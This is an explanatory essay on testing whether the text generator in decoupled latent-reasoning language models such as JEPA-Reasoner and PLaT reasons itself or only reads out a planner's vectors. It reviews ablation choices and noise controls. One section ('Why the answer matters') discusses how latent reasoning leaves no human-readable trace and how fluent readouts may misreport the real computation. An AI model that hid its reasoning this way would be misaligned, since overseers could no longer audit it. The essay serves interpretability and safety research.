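# Testing whether a language generator reasons or only reads out a separate planner's output

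## Language models with a separate planner, and what "only reading out" means

A decoupled language model produces text with two neural networks. The planner computes with lists of numbers and produces no text, and the generator turns those numbers into text. Developers usually want the planner to do the reasoning and the generator to do only the wording. It is hard to tell from the text whether a trained model works this way, because a generator that also reasons can produce text that looks the same. Researchers therefore destroy, swap, edit or withhold the numbers the generator receives and examine the resulting text.

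### From tokens to plans

An ordinary language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It writes autoregressively, meaning it picks a token, adds it to the text so far, and uses the longer text to pick the next one. *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) explains that the model chooses each token in two steps. The network first computes a hidden state, which is a single vector, or list of numbers, for the current position. It then converts that vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary and picks one. Anything else the vector represented, such as another next step that looked nearly as good, is lost when the model picks the token.

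Much of the information in a model's hidden state can be lost when the model turns it into a token. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) puts a token at about 15 bits and a hidden state of 2,560 numbers at about 40,960 bits, though the second figure measures storage space and is therefore an upper limit on what the vector could carry. *Tyler* (2026) points out that in an ordinary model, each reasoning state has to be turned into a token before it can affect what comes next. Latent reasoning removes that requirement. For example, an earlier model called Coconut feeds its hidden state straight back in as the next input, without choosing a word. Hidden states used this way are called "latent" vectors.

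Coconut is a single network that takes its silent steps and then writes the answer itself. A decoupled model instead passes the vectors to a second module with its own parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). These vectors are the plan.

### How two decoupled models run

In *JEPA-Reasoner*, Liu and Chen (2025) built their model from transformers, the standard kind of network behind language models. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a family of models that learn to predict vectors instead of pixels or words. The planner, called the Reasoner, turns the prompt into vectors and computes the next vector in the sequence. It then rescales that vector to length one and uses it as input for the next step. The Reasoner has no layer for converting vectors into words, so the model produces no text until the sequence of vectors is complete.

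The chain then goes to the generator, called the Talker, which comes in two forms. The Mono-Talker can take in only vectors, and it produces the whole token sequence in one pass. The Dual-Talker can also take in text. Some of its layers process the plan, and others generate text token by token, using both the plan and the text so far.

The Reasoner first learns ordinary next-token prediction. Liu and Chen then remove its word-producing layer and train it to predict the vectors for the next stretch of text. Finally, they freeze its parameters and train the Talker to reconstruct the original text from the Reasoner's vectors. They write that the Talker "is not able to make predictions", but this is better taken as a description of the job they gave it. Training rewards the Talker for each correct token, however it produces that token. If the plan leaves out something the Talker could work out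 for itself, training favors learning to do so.

On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems, a Reasoner with a Mono-Talker scored 51.9% when the prompt included eight worked examples. An ordinary transformer trained on the same data scored 20.8%. Because the 51.9% is a score for the pair, it doesn't show how the Reasoner and the Mono-Talker divide the work.

The other example is PLaT (Planning with Latent Thoughts), introduced in *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (Wang, Peng and Liu, 2026). In the first version, from January 2026, the Planner shared most of its parameters with the generator, called the Decoder. The revised version gives the Decoder its own parameters, so only that version is fully decoupled.

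PLaT works through a solution in short segments. Its Planner takes the question and computes a vector that stands for up to eight tokens of worked solution. It computes each later vector from the question and the earlier vectors. The Decoder receives only the current vector, without the question or the rest of the chain, and writes the segment that vector stands for. PLaT can also skip most of the writing by having the Decoder check whether each vector contains the beginning of the final answer. If it doesn't, the Planner moves on to the next vector.

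Liu and Chen train the Talker on the output of a finished Reasoner, whereas Wang and colleagues train Planner and Decoder together. Joint training can produce any division of labour that gets the text right, including one in which the Decoder does some of the arithmetic.

### What the factorisation settles

Liu and Chen express the decoupling in one line of probability. With R for the plan and X for the text, they assume that

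P(R, X) = P(R) · P(X | R)

In words, the probability of getting this plan together with this text is the probability of the plan, times the probability of the text given the plan. On its own the equation says almost nothing, since the product rule of probability makes it true of any two random quantities. The substance is in the two update rules that go with it:

rₜ = f(rₜ₋₁)

x̂ₜ ~ g(rₜ, x̂₁, …, x̂ₜ₋₁)

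According to the top line, each plan vector r is a fixed function of the plan vector before it. According to the bottom line, each token x̂ is a random draw, with odds that depend on the current plan vector and on the tokens already written. No token appears in the rule for the plan. Changing a token therefore changes no later plan vector, which Liu and Chen write as a derivative: ∂rₜ₊₁/∂x̂ₜ = 0. Suppose the Talker writes a wrong name early in a paragraph. In an ordinary model that name becomes part of the input to all further reasoning. Here the Reasoner never receives it. (The Dual-Talker does, since it conditions on its own earlier words, so the text can still go wrong in places.)

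This guarantee protects the planner from the generator's mistakes, but it doesn't limit what or how much the generator computes from the plan. A lookup table that maps each vector to a word satisfies the equation, and so does a generator that takes three numbers from the plan and does arithmetic on them. The equation also leaves out the prompt. If the generator receives the prompt Q as well, the second factor is P(X | R, Q), and information can reach the text without passing through the planner.

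PLaT gives an idea of how much a plan can leave open. Wang and colleagues held the plan fixed, sampled the Decoder's output ten times per question, and found on average about 4.6 different texts for the same group of vectors. In one case the Decoder's most probable answer had the wrong sign, while a random sample from the same vectors gave the correct number. The plan had not settled the answer, though a lucky sample is hardly reasoning. The first version of PLaT also had a training stage that rewarded correct answers and valid equations while the Planner stayed frozen, so any improvement from that stage must come from changes in the Decoder.

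### Three boxes of apples

Suppose a system is asked how many apples are left if there are three boxes of four apples each and someone eats two apples. Somewhere between the prompt and the printed "10", the system has to multiply 3 by 4 and subtract 2.

If the plan encodes 10, the planner has done the arithmetic and the generator is only doing readout, which means putting into words a conclusion that the plan already contains.

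The plan may instead encode only 3, 4 and 2, along with some indication of what happens to them. In that case, the planner has selected the relevant numbers, but the generator does the multiplication and subtraction.

The generator may instead solve the problem from the prompt, as any small language model might, without using what the plan encodes. The text would then be the same whether the planner had computed 10, 11, or nothing useful.

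The generator performs independent inference when it reaches a conclusion that the plan does not contain, by its own computation on the plan, the prompt or the knowledge stored in its parameters. This includes doing the sums itself, whether the numbers come from the plan or the prompt. Stored knowledge matters less in the apple problem than in factual questions. For example, if the plan encodes only "capital of France", the generator has to supply "Paris".

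Real systems may well mix these. In PLaT, for example, the training solutions are strings of equations cut into short segments. The Planner could compute 12 and produce a vector that encodes "12 − 2", and the Decoder, having written "12 − 2 =", could supply the 10. Each module would then have done one step of a two-step problem. In other systems, the generator could read out the planner's answers to easy questions and finish the hard ones itself, or both modules could compute the answer, so that either could supply it if the other failed.

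This distinction depends on what "contain" means. If a plan encodes 3, 4 and 2 and the operations on them, then in a strict information-theoretic sense it also contains 10, because 10 follows from the rest. The two plans differ in how much work it takes to extract the 10. Researchers met the same problem with probes, small networks trained to extract a property from a model's vectors. A powerful enough probe can compute the property instead of finding it. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) describes ease of extraction as hard to define rigorously and reports no known attempt to do so. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, took a more practical approach and measured how much usable information a representation adds beyond a baseline. For a decoupled model, the natural baseline is the prompt. If a simple probe can get 10 from the plan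 but not from the encoded question, the planner has probably done the arithmetic, but this doesn't show whether the generator uses the result.

Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CALR*, measured a case of a generator that works from the prompt. They studied visual latent reasoners, whose vectors represent images of written-out solutions. Unlike in JEPA-Reasoner and PLaT, the part that answers normally receives both the question and the vectors, and it may share its parameters with the part that makes the vectors. In DLR-SFT, one of these systems, text decoded from the vectors recovered intermediate reasoning, but the answers hardly depended on it. Deleting the vectors lowered accuracy only from 53% to 51%, while hiding the question from the answering part lowered it to 1%.

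In a second system, RoT, deleting the vectors or replacing them with random ones cut accuracy from 43% to 1%, but using vectors made for a different problem left it at 42%. The answering part needed vectors of the right kind, but it made almost no difference which problem they came from. For any such system, Wei and colleagues therefore test whether the answer depends on the vectors and whether the vectors carry a valid derivation for the problem at hand. DLR-SFT fails the first test and RoT fails the second. Even in a system that passes both, the answering part could in principle do part of the calculation itself.

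### Why the answer matters

Latent vectors have no inherent meaning in words, so a model that reasons in them leaves no human-readable trace to check. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) starts from this safety concern. A decoupled model has a generator that puts the vectors into words, but its text can report the planner's reasoning only if the generator reads that reasoning out. If the generator solved the apple problem itself, "3 × 4 = 12, 12 − 2 = 10" is at best an account of the generator's own work, and the planner may have been computing something else. The generator must also read out the steps as well as the answer, because a generator that receives only "10" can still write plausible steps leading to it. Liu and Chen conclude that their Talker "serves primarily as a readout mechanism", based on a small test in which they corrupted its inputs. Wang and colleagues are more cautious about PLaT,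 warning that fluent readouts may not describe the computation that produced an answer and that their usefulness for auditing is unverified.

### What an ablation is

The main way to find out is ablation, which means removing or replacing one part of a system to see what the rest does without it. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, borrowed the word from biology in the 1970s. Kshirsagar explains that intervention is necessary because a vector can track a property that the model never uses. For example, a probe might find 10 in the plan every time while the generator gets its 10 from the prompt. To check whether the generator uses the plan, someone has to change the plan and see whether the answer changes.

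A transformer has no null value for a component's output, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) notes, so ablating a component means replacing its output with some other value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists the usual replacements, which include zeros, an average over many inputs, the value from a different input, and random noise. There is no reason to expect the network to treat zero as neutral.

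The choice of intervention can decide the result. Kshirsagar trained a single model, with no separate generator, to play chess after a few silent steps, then altered the latent vectors from those steps. Replacing the vectors with random noise of matching size, or with one fixed vector for every board, did not change the model's rate of legal moves. Removing them from the sequence lowered the rate slightly, and replacing them with exact zeros lowered it from 61% to 9%. Testing only zeros would have suggested that the model depended heavily on what its silent steps encoded, while testing only noise would have suggested that it did not.

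Researchers also use the word "ablation" for two different procedures. One replaces a module's input while a trained system runs. The parameters don't change, and the ablated part is missing only "for that specific run", as *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) puts it. The other changes the design and trains the system again, as Wang and colleagues did when they built versions of PLaT whose Decoder receives more than the current vector.

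Replacing the input shows how a particular trained generator behaves without its plan. But the replacement may be off-distribution, meaning unlike anything the generator received in training, so the result may reveal little about how the generator normally works. For example, a generator that produces gibberish when its plan is all zeros might still do the apple arithmetic whenever it receives a proper plan. Retraining avoids strange inputs, but it produces a different generator. If a version trained without any plan learns to get 10 from the prompt, that shows the task can be learned that way, but not whether the original generator ever did it. The Talker test behind Liu and Chen's claim replaces the inputs of an already trained Talker.

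## A small demonstration: five inputs to the JEPA-Reasoner Talker

Liu and Chen describe their Talker test in an appendix to *JEPA-Reasoner*. They set out to show that the Reasoner's plan drives the reasoning, so that the Talker cannot bypass it "to perform independent inference", and that the Talker can turn vectors into grammatical, coherent English. They conclude that the Talker "cannot reason on its own". The test consists of five short outputs, so readers can check that conclusion against each one.

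### The two inputs and the five conditions

Liu and Chen wanted output that people could read, so for this test they built the Reasoner from transformer layers trained on C4, a large collection of web pages, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The Talker in this test, called the Dual-Talker, receives both a plan and some opening text.

The opening text is normally "Francis Bacon was an English philosopher and statesman who", the first ten tokens of a sample about Bacon. The rest of the sample lists offices he held under King James I and mentions that he argued for the importance of natural philosophy. A second sample describes Jean-Paul Sartre as a French philosopher and a key figure in existentialism. Both samples come from the training data.

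In the baseline condition, the Talker receives the Bacon plan and the Bacon opening. In each of the other four conditions, Liu and Chen replace one of these inputs and keep the other. One of the replacements is Gaussian noise, which is random numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Plan | Opening tokens | What the Talker wrote after the opening |
|---|---|---|
| Bacon | Bacon | "served as Attorney General and Lord Chancellor of England", and on to the sample's last words, "remained influential" |
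| Random string | Bacon | "TGvIUujapaUYDIUbIyuTviuiYtvU" |
| Bacon | Random characters | "served as Attorney General and Lord Chancellor of England", but later "Richardson argued" where the sample has "Bacon argued" |
| Gaussian noise | Bacon | "0 not deathsardumn technicalipt'tputalase2006", and more of the same kind |
| Sartre | Bacon | ", political activist, biographer, and literary critic. Zartre was one of the key figures", and on to the end of the Sartre sample |

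### Noise destroyed the English as well

Liu and Chen's main claim is that the Talker does no independent reasoning. They present the noise output as proof, because the Talker produced nothing meaningful without a proper plan. The output shows that the Talker needs a usable plan to write anything sensible, but it doesn't show what the Talker does with one.

The trouble is that noise removed too much. Everyone agrees that the Talker does the wording, and a network that has learned to word English sentences should at least be able to follow "statesman who" with a verb. With noise for a plan, it couldn't do even that. The noise disabled an ability that the Talker certainly has, so the lack of reasoning in the same output is no sign that the Talker never reasons. (The noise was probably also much larger than any real plan, since the Reasoner scales its vectors to length one.)

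In the apple problem, noise would reduce a Talker to gibberish whether it reads out 10 or works out 10 from 3, 4 and 2, so the failure doesn't show which it does.

The noise output does count against the possibility that the Talker ignores the plan and continues from the opening text alone. The ten Bacon tokens were still there, and an ordinary language model trained on the Bacon sample might well have finished the sentence from them. *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026) tested models that reason about images partly in latent vectors, replacing those vectors with ones from a blank image, from an example with a different answer, or with noise of matching size. The rest of the input stayed in place, and the accuracy of one model, UniVLR, changed by at most half a percentage point. The paper warns that in a test like this, a model can bypass the vectors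 by using the remaining input. Liu and Chen's test also left the opening text in place, but the Talker did not finish the sentence from it.

Even this result may depend on the noise, because large random vectors could have disrupted the layers that process the opening text and left the Talker unable to use it. A less disruptive replacement, such as the average of many real plans, would have been a fairer test.

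### The Sartre plan changed the subject but not the fluency

The Sartre plan is a much better replacement because it is a real plan of the kind the Talker was trained to read, and only its pairing with an opening about Bacon was unusual. The text turned to Sartre immediately and stayed mostly fluent, which suggests that the Talker needs a realistic plan to write fluent English and takes its subject from that plan.

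Where the two samples meet, the text reads "statesman who, political activist", which isn't grammatical. A writer trying to make sense of the opening would have put something like "who was also a political activist". The Talker instead continued the Sartre sample from the middle of a list.

The point where the Talker picked up the Sartre sample also suggests that it put the plan's eleventh position into words, regardless of the text before it. The opening supplies ten tokens, so the Talker starts writing at the eleventh. In the Sartre sample, the words before ", political activist" are "Jean-Paul Sartre was a French philosopher", which would come to about ten tokens if the model splits the name into several pieces, as most language models would.

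This is good evidence of readout, and it supports Liu and Chen's view better than the noise output they rely on. It also weakens their claim that the Talker produces grammatical English, since the sentence becomes ungrammatical exactly where the Talker needed to reconcile its two inputs. But the output is evidence only about where the topic and wording came from. No item in a list of Sartre's occupations follows from the others, so the Talker had no opportunity to draw a conclusion of its own.

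### "Bacon" became "Richardson"

When Liu and Chen kept the Bacon plan but replaced the opening with random characters, the Talker still wrote the rest of the Bacon sample almost word for word. Elsewhere in the paper, they cite this as evidence that the Talker can recover from mistakes in the text it has already written. But the Talker got one word wrong, writing "Richardson argued" where the sample has "Bacon argued for the importance of natural philosophy".

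The plan was clean in this condition, so the name "Bacon" should have survived if the plan alone determined every word. Other names did survive, including "England" and "King James". Unlike them, "Bacon" also appears in the opening, which Liu and Chen had overwritten with random characters. The plan may have indicated that a surname belonged at that point without fully determining which one, and the Talker may normally get the name from the text before it.

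"Zartre" partly fits this explanation. In that condition too, the opening lacked the planned name, and the Talker got the name wrong. But the opening contained another surname, "Bacon", and the Talker didn't copy it. Its output was one letter away from "Sartre", so the Sartre plan must have carried a good deal of information about the name. The Bacon plan may have been less precise, or "Richardson" may just have been an unlucky random draw. Liu and Chen print one output for each condition, which is too few to tell.

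If the Talker normally gets the name from the earlier text, it has to infer that the man who argued for natural philosophy is the man named at the start, which the plan doesn't do for it. This inference is much simpler than solving a maths problem, but the Talker makes it with its own computation. If this happens at all, the claim that the Talker "cannot reason on its own" is too strong.

Another experiment in *JEPA-Reasoner* measured how wrong tokens affect accuracy. Liu and Chen generated strings of 600 to 700 symbols from an artificial grammar with only three symbols. They replaced some of the input symbols with wrong ones and had a Reasoner with a Dual-Talker continue the string. With 30% of the input wrong, the pair kept 73% of its normal accuracy at the fourth step, and an ordinary transformer kept 66%. Their absolute accuracies were 48.7% and 45.2%, though the transformer was slightly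 more accurate on clean input. This is some evidence that the pair resists bad input. But the errors were in the input to the pair as a whole, so the scores don't show which module was responsible for the resistance.

### The string that Liu and Chen didn't print

The random string may be the most useful of the five conditions, but it is also the hardest to interpret. A plan consists of vectors, so the string's characters had to be converted into vectors. Liu and Chen don't explain whether the Reasoner processed the string as ordinary text or whether they converted it some other way.

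Either way, the Talker's output looks like a copy of a random string. It is a run of capital and small letters with no spaces, while the noise output contains whole English words such as "technical", "virtually" and "results". If the Talker were failing only because it lacked a sensible plan, the two outputs should look more alike. The difference suggests that the random string reached the Talker in a readable form and that the Talker wrote it out.

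An exact copy of the random string would be the test's best evidence of readout. No model can guess such a string from an opening about Francis Bacon or from anything stored in its parameters, so every letter would have to come from the plan. The appendix gives only the output, not the input string, so readers can't compare them. Even an exact match would show only that the Talker can transcribe a plan, since a Talker that also does sums the plan leaves unfinished could still copy a string from it.

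### Sentences from the training data

A more serious problem is that the Talker may have memorised both samples. It was trained to reconstruct text from the Reasoner's vectors, and both samples were in its training data. The Bacon sample contains the phrase "guided by the scientific, his works remained influential", where a word such as "method" seems to be missing. With the random opening, the Talker reproduced this phrase exactly. A model composing a sentence about Bacon, rather than copying one, is very unlikely to leave out the same word by chance.

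The wording therefore came from the training sample, but it could have reached the output in two ways. The plan might encode the sentence nearly word by word, with the Talker reading it out. Or the plan might be a cue that encodes little more than which sample this is, and the Talker might reproduce the sample from its own parameters. In that case the Talker would be supplying the fact "Attorney General", which is the kind of contribution Liu and Chen wanted to rule out.

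The Sartre output fits both explanations, because a Sartre plan could either spell out the text or cue a memorised one. Picking up the sample at the right token also fits both, since a model reciting from memory could start at the eleventh token. The wrong names make pure recitation unlikely. A model reciting a sentence about Bacon from memory ought to get "Bacon" right, and "Richardson" and "Zartre" look more like imperfect readings of an imprecise vector. But the Talker could still read some words from the plan and recite others from memory. Liu and Chen could have avoided the problem by using sentences written after they collected the training data, since the Talker couldn't have memorised them.

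It is also unclear how much planning the Reasoner did. Liu and Chen name the Bacon sample as the input to both the Reasoner and the Talker, and they don't say that they held back the part after the opening. If the Reasoner received the whole sample, it had little or nothing to work out, and its vectors may have only encoded that text. In a separate tree-search experiment, Liu and Chen report that the Reasoner's vectors are blends of the vectors for vocabulary items. A plan made of such blends could be close to a word-for-word copy of the text. The test would then show one module encoding a sentence and another decoding it, without either module reasoning.

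### No score, and no problem to solve

A test with one output per condition can show only that something happened once, so it can't reveal partial effects. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) added random noise to the latent vectors of several single-network models just before they wrote their answers. The score of one model, Coconut, fell from about 34% to about 20% on GSM8K. Someone who looked at a single problem would have seen only a right or wrong answer, and could have concluded that the answer depended on the vectors entirely or not at all. Across the benchmark, the model lost many of its correct answers but kept others, which the paper takes as a sign of shortcuts around the latent reasoning. The Talker isn't built like Coconut, but five outputs can't rule out a similar partial effect.

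In their study of visual reasoners, Wei and colleagues also checked whether the vectors themselves carried valid reasoning. The Talker test has no such check. Liu and Chen examine only the output text, not the contents of the Bacon plan, so they can't identify anything in the text that the plan lacked.

The choice of biography makes this worse, because the two samples consist of facts that a model either has or doesn't have, and no sentence follows from another. A Talker that can reason would therefore have written the same text as one that can't. The test would have been more relevant if a sample had included the years of Bacon's birth and death and then his age when he died, which the Talker could have calculated. Liu and Chen could then have checked whether the plan contained the age or only the two years. They could also have altered one of the years in the plan to see whether the age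 in the text changed.

### A different Talker did the maths

*JEPA-Reasoner* does include problems that require reasoning, but it tests them with a different Talker from the one in the appendix. The GSM8K score came from a Reasoner with 694 million parameters and a Mono-Talker with 198 million, so the findings about the Dual-Talker may not apply to it.

In some respects the Mono-Talker is easier to defend as a pure reader. It can't copy a name from its earlier text, which it doesn't receive, or take the question directly from the prompt. When Liu and Chen increased the number of worked examples in the prompt from five to eight, the pair's accuracy rose from 39.4% to 51.9%, while the ordinary transformer's went from 20.7% to 20.8%. The extra examples could affect the Mono-Talker only through the Reasoner's vectors, so those vectors must have become more useful. They could have contained more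 correct answers, or represented the numbers and operations more clearly and left the Mono-Talker to finish the calculation.

Liu and Chen attribute most of the gain over the transformer to the change from predicting tokens to reasoning in vectors. They argue that the Reasoner learned little new during its conversion, which took only 13,000 steps after 300,000 of ordinary pretraining, used the same data, and rewarded smooth movement from one vector to the next rather than correct logic. This is a reasonable argument that extra training didn't teach the Reasoner more maths, but it leaves out the Talker.

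The comparison transformer is the pretrained network that Liu and Chen converted into the Reasoner, and it had no Talker. The Talker added 198 million parameters, more than a fifth of the pair's total, and had its own training. If the Reasoner learned little new, the Talker is a more plausible source of some of the improvement. A fairer comparison would attach a Talker of the same size to the unconverted transformer, train it the same way, and compare the two pairs.

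The paper also reports the score inconsistently. Its tables give 51.9% with eight examples, but the discussion comparing the model with its rivals gives 48.2% and calculates the model's lead from that figure. Both numbers are more than double the transformer's, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the main result. The paper doesn't include a version of the appendix test on this pair. Giving the Mono-Talker plans from other maths problems and scoring the answers would have tested the generator that produced the headline result, on a task where it might have had some reasoning to do.

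### Whether the result would hold up again

Neither Liu and Chen nor anyone else appears to have published a larger version of the Talker test. Repetition matters here because even ablations with proper scores can fail to replicate. *The Latent That Never Was* (2026) repeated a well-known ablation of ACT, a robot-control model in which an encoder supplies a latent vector to a decoder that produces the movements. In the original experiment, the robot succeeded less often without the encoder. In the repeat, which used the original code, average success over two tasks was 26.0% with the encoder and 45.2% without it. That ablation retrained the model, whereas Liu and Chen changed the inputs of a trained one, so the Talker result may not be fragile for the same reasons. But it rests on far less data than the ACT result did.

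The ACT study also used positive controls to check that its measurements could detect a useful latent vector when there was one. The Talker test has no equivalent. Researchers could add one by training a Talker on plans that contain only the numbers and operations in a problem, so that the Talker has to do the arithmetic itself, and then giving it the same kinds of input that Liu and Chen used. This Talker would very likely produce gibberish from noise, and it would probably switch to another problem when given that problem's plan. If it did, the five conditions would not distinguish a Talker that reasons from one that only reads out the plan.

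## Replacing the plan with noise

A generator can fail after its plan is replaced for two reasons, which Li and Janson (2024) call deletion and spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Deletion is the loss of information that the original vector carried. Spoofing is the effect of the replacement itself, which can make the network treat the input as a different input or push the network into a state that no training example produced.

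Only deleting the plan measures what it contributed. Replacing the plan with noise left the Talker unable to write even ordinary English, and spoofing was probably part of the cause.

### How far the noise was from a real plan

The noise in the Talker test had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Each squared entry of this noise averages 1, so a noise vector z with d entries has a length of about √d:

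‖z‖ ≈ √d, which is about 31 when d = 960

A real plan vector always has length 1. The figure of 960 is the width of the model Liu and Chen trained on their artificial grammar, and they don't give the width of the model in the Talker test. A narrower model would have the same problem. Their tree-search model has a width of 384, and at that width noise vectors would have a length of about 20.

Liu and Chen don't mention scaling the noise down. Transformer layers usually rescale their inputs, which could undo part of the difference in length between the noise and plan vectors. Rescaling couldn't correct the direction, though. Two random directions in 960 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a noise vector points nowhere near the plan vector it replaces. It also has no relation to the noise vector at the next position. The Talker's training contained no inputs like these, so its gibberish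 may show only that the input was unreadable.

### Between a little noise and nothing but noise

Liu and Chen ran a much gentler test on the grammar model, adding noise to the plan vectors instead of replacing them. The noise had a standard deviation of up to 15% of the largest value in the model's output vectors. The Reasoner produced eight vectors, the Talker turned these into eight symbols, and an answer counted as correct only if the last four symbols were all right.

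The pair's exact-match accuracy was 0.4588 without noise, 0.4681 with 5% noise, 0.4643 with 10% and 0.4468 with 15%. Accuracy fell by only 0.012 at the highest noise level and rose at the two lower levels, so some of this variation is probably chance. Coconut's accuracy fell by almost the same amount in the same test, from 0.3740 to 0.3629, so the pair was more accurate than Coconut but hardly more resistant to noise.

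No entry in a vector of length 1 can exceed 1, so the standard deviation of this noise was at most 0.15. It was probably much smaller. If the 960 entries of a plan vector roughly follow a bell curve, the largest is about 0.1, so the strongest noise had a standard deviation of about 0.016. Such a noise vector is about half as long as the plan vector it is added to. By this estimate, the noise in the Talker test was about sixty times stronger, and it replaced the plan entirely.

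The two tests therefore cover only the extremes, and they used different models on different tasks. Testing a single noise level can be misleading even in well-studied models. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that results from this kind of corruption depend heavily on its strength. A model can still find the right completion when the noise is slightly weaker than in a well-known experiment on factual recall.

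Measuring accuracy at noise levels between the extremes would be more informative, because reading out and calculating should fail at different rates. Suppose researchers gradually added noise to the plans for apple problems. The generator would have to recover only one number from the noisy plan to read out 10, but three numbers (3, 4 and 2) to calculate it. If each number stays readable 90% of the time, independently of the others, a generator that reads would be right 90% of the time and one that calculates would be right 0.9³, or about 73%, of the time.

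Mistakes would also help distinguish the two cases. A generator that calculates and misreads the 4 as a 5 would answer 13, the correct result for the misread quantity. One that only reads out the planner's output might write "five apples" and still answer 10.

The percentages alone wouldn't settle whether the generator reasons, since a plan might encode its conclusion less robustly than its quantities. But repeated answers like 13 would be hard to explain unless the generator was doing arithmetic. For the test to work, researchers would have to add the noise after the planner had finished. Liu and Chen added theirs at each step, apparently while the Reasoner was still computing, so the planner could have misread the 4 and produced the 13 itself.

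### Zeros, averages and better noise

The crudest replacement is a vector of zeros, which has length 0 and no direction, so it resembles no plan that JEPA-Reasoner produces. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that a transformer's components all read from and add to a shared running total. Setting even an irrelevant component to zero can therefore also give later components an input unlike any they received in training. Replacing the component's output with its average is less disruptive, because the average still supplies whatever the component adds regardless of the input.

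An average plan would keep what plans have in common, perhaps including that English text should follow, without identifying any particular text. For JEPA-Reasoner, researchers would have to rescale the average to length 1, because averaging many length-1 vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector.

White noise consists of independent random numbers with the same spread in every direction. Like a real plan, it varies from one position to the next. Researchers can make it more realistic by measuring the mean and covariance of real plans and drawing noise that matches both. The covariance records how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. Matched noise still lacks the order of the plan's steps and any finer pattern.

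Li and Janson measured how much of the damage comes from spoofing. They ablated components of GPT-2 small, an early language model, while it completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For each component, they used training to find the constant replacement that did the least damage. A constant contains no information about the particular sentence, so if another replacement that also contains none does more damage, the extra damage must come from spoofing.

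For the median component, the best constant did only 11% as much damage as zeros, 18% as much as real values taken from other sentences, and 33% as much as the average. Even averages therefore tended to make a component look about three times as important as it was. Values from other sentences did more harm than averages; they are realistic, but they give the network specific but wrong information.

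No replacement is neutral, so it helps to try more than one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used zeros in its main experiments and repeated them with averages to check that the findings didn't depend on the choice of replacement. Anyone with a trained Talker could do the same.

### Interlat's noise controls

*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the most thorough set of noise controls. It presents Interlat, a system built from two language models. The first, the sender, writes a plan for a household task but passes on the hidden states behind its words instead of the words. The second, the actor, receives these vectors through a small trained adapter and has 20 steps to complete the task in ALFWorld, a text simulation of a house with commands such as "open", "take" and "heat".

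Unlike the generator in a decoupled model, Interlat's actor also receives the task in words and the result of each action, so it can do a good deal without the sender.

Du and colleagues chose each control to answer a particular question:

- Removing the message measures what communication is worth, and sending the plan as text compares words with vectors.
- A message from a different task tests whether the actor uses the content of the message or only needs something that looks like one.
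- Adding noise with the covariance of real messages tests how much the actor depends on fine detail. White noise is the comparison without that covariance.
- Replacing the whole message with matched noise tests whether the actor uses anything beyond the mean and covariance. One version has a mean of zero and the other has the real mean.
- Randomly rotating the vectors keeps their mean and covariance but scrambles what their directions stand for.

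The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three runs. The first number in each cell is for the benchmark's "seen" tasks and the second for its "unseen" ones.

| What the actor received | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | LLaMA3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right message | 70.5 / 65.4 | 61.2 / 57.5 | 70.7 / 70.9 |
| The plan as text | 64.3 / 62.4 | 54.5 / 47.3 | 62.9 / 60.8 |
| No message | 62.1 / 62.2 | 50.5 / 44.0 | 63.6 / 58.4 |
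| Another task's message | 61.4 / 61.9 | 53.6 / 47.0 | 65.0 / 63.4 |
| Right message plus covariance-shaped noise, half strength | 64.3 / 61.0 | 53.3 / 46.8 | 64.3 / 65.7 |
| The same, full strength | 63.8 / 63.7 | 53.1 / 44.5 | 58.6 / 64.9 |
| White noise | 61.9 / 61.2 | 57.4 / 57.2 | 61.4 / 64.9 |
| Matched covariance, mean of zero | 60.0 / 61.9 | 13.8 / 13.2 | 57.9 / 66.4 |
| Matched covariance and mean | 65.7 / 64.9 | 44.5 / 34.3 | 60.7 / 64.9 |
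| Random rotation | 57.9 / 63.7 | 59.1 / 52.0 | 57.9 / 63.4 |

The smallest actor shows most clearly how noise can mislead. It completed 50.5% of the seen tasks without any message, but only 13.8% with zero-mean noise. Missing information can't explain that drop, because the actor had no information from the sender in either case. The noise stopped it from using an ability it had. Someone who ran only the noise control could have concluded that the actor could do almost nothing without its sender. Liu and Chen draw the same kind of conclusion from the Talker's gibberish.

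Giving the noise the real mean raised the score from 13.8% to 44.5%, which recovered most of the loss. The mean may have carried information about the task, since Du and colleagues appear to calculate it from the message being replaced. It may also have made the noise less disruptive to the actor. The scores can't separate these two effects.

White noise did surprisingly little harm to the same actor, which scored 57.2% on unseen tasks with it and 57.5% with the right message. Du and colleagues list white noise among the disturbances they add to a message, but also describe it as a control drawn from random numbers, so it is unclear whether the noise was added to the real message or replaced it. If it was added, the real message may still have been easy to read. If it replaced the message, the least realistic noise did the least damage, which suggests that realism is a poor guide to what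 a network can tolerate.

Du and colleagues conclude that the actor relies on the content and fine structure of the messages. They report that scores drop substantially when the actor receives another task's message, and drop further with matched noise or a rotated message. On the seen tasks, two of the three relevant scores for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen actor fit this description. But noise with the real mean and covariance scored 65.7%, above both the wrong message and no message. With rotated messages, the smallest actor scored 59.1%, close to its normal score. For the LLaMA actor on unseen tasks, every kind of noise scored five to eight points higher than no message. The right message had the highest score in every column, so its content seems to matter, but the controls don't follow the order this explanation predicts.

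Training also affects the result for the wrong message. Unlike the Talker, Du and colleagues' actor received messages from other tasks during training and was rewarded for responding differently to them than to the right ones. The wrong message is therefore a familiar kind of input, which is an advantage over noise, but the drop partly reflects what the actor learned to do with wrong messages.

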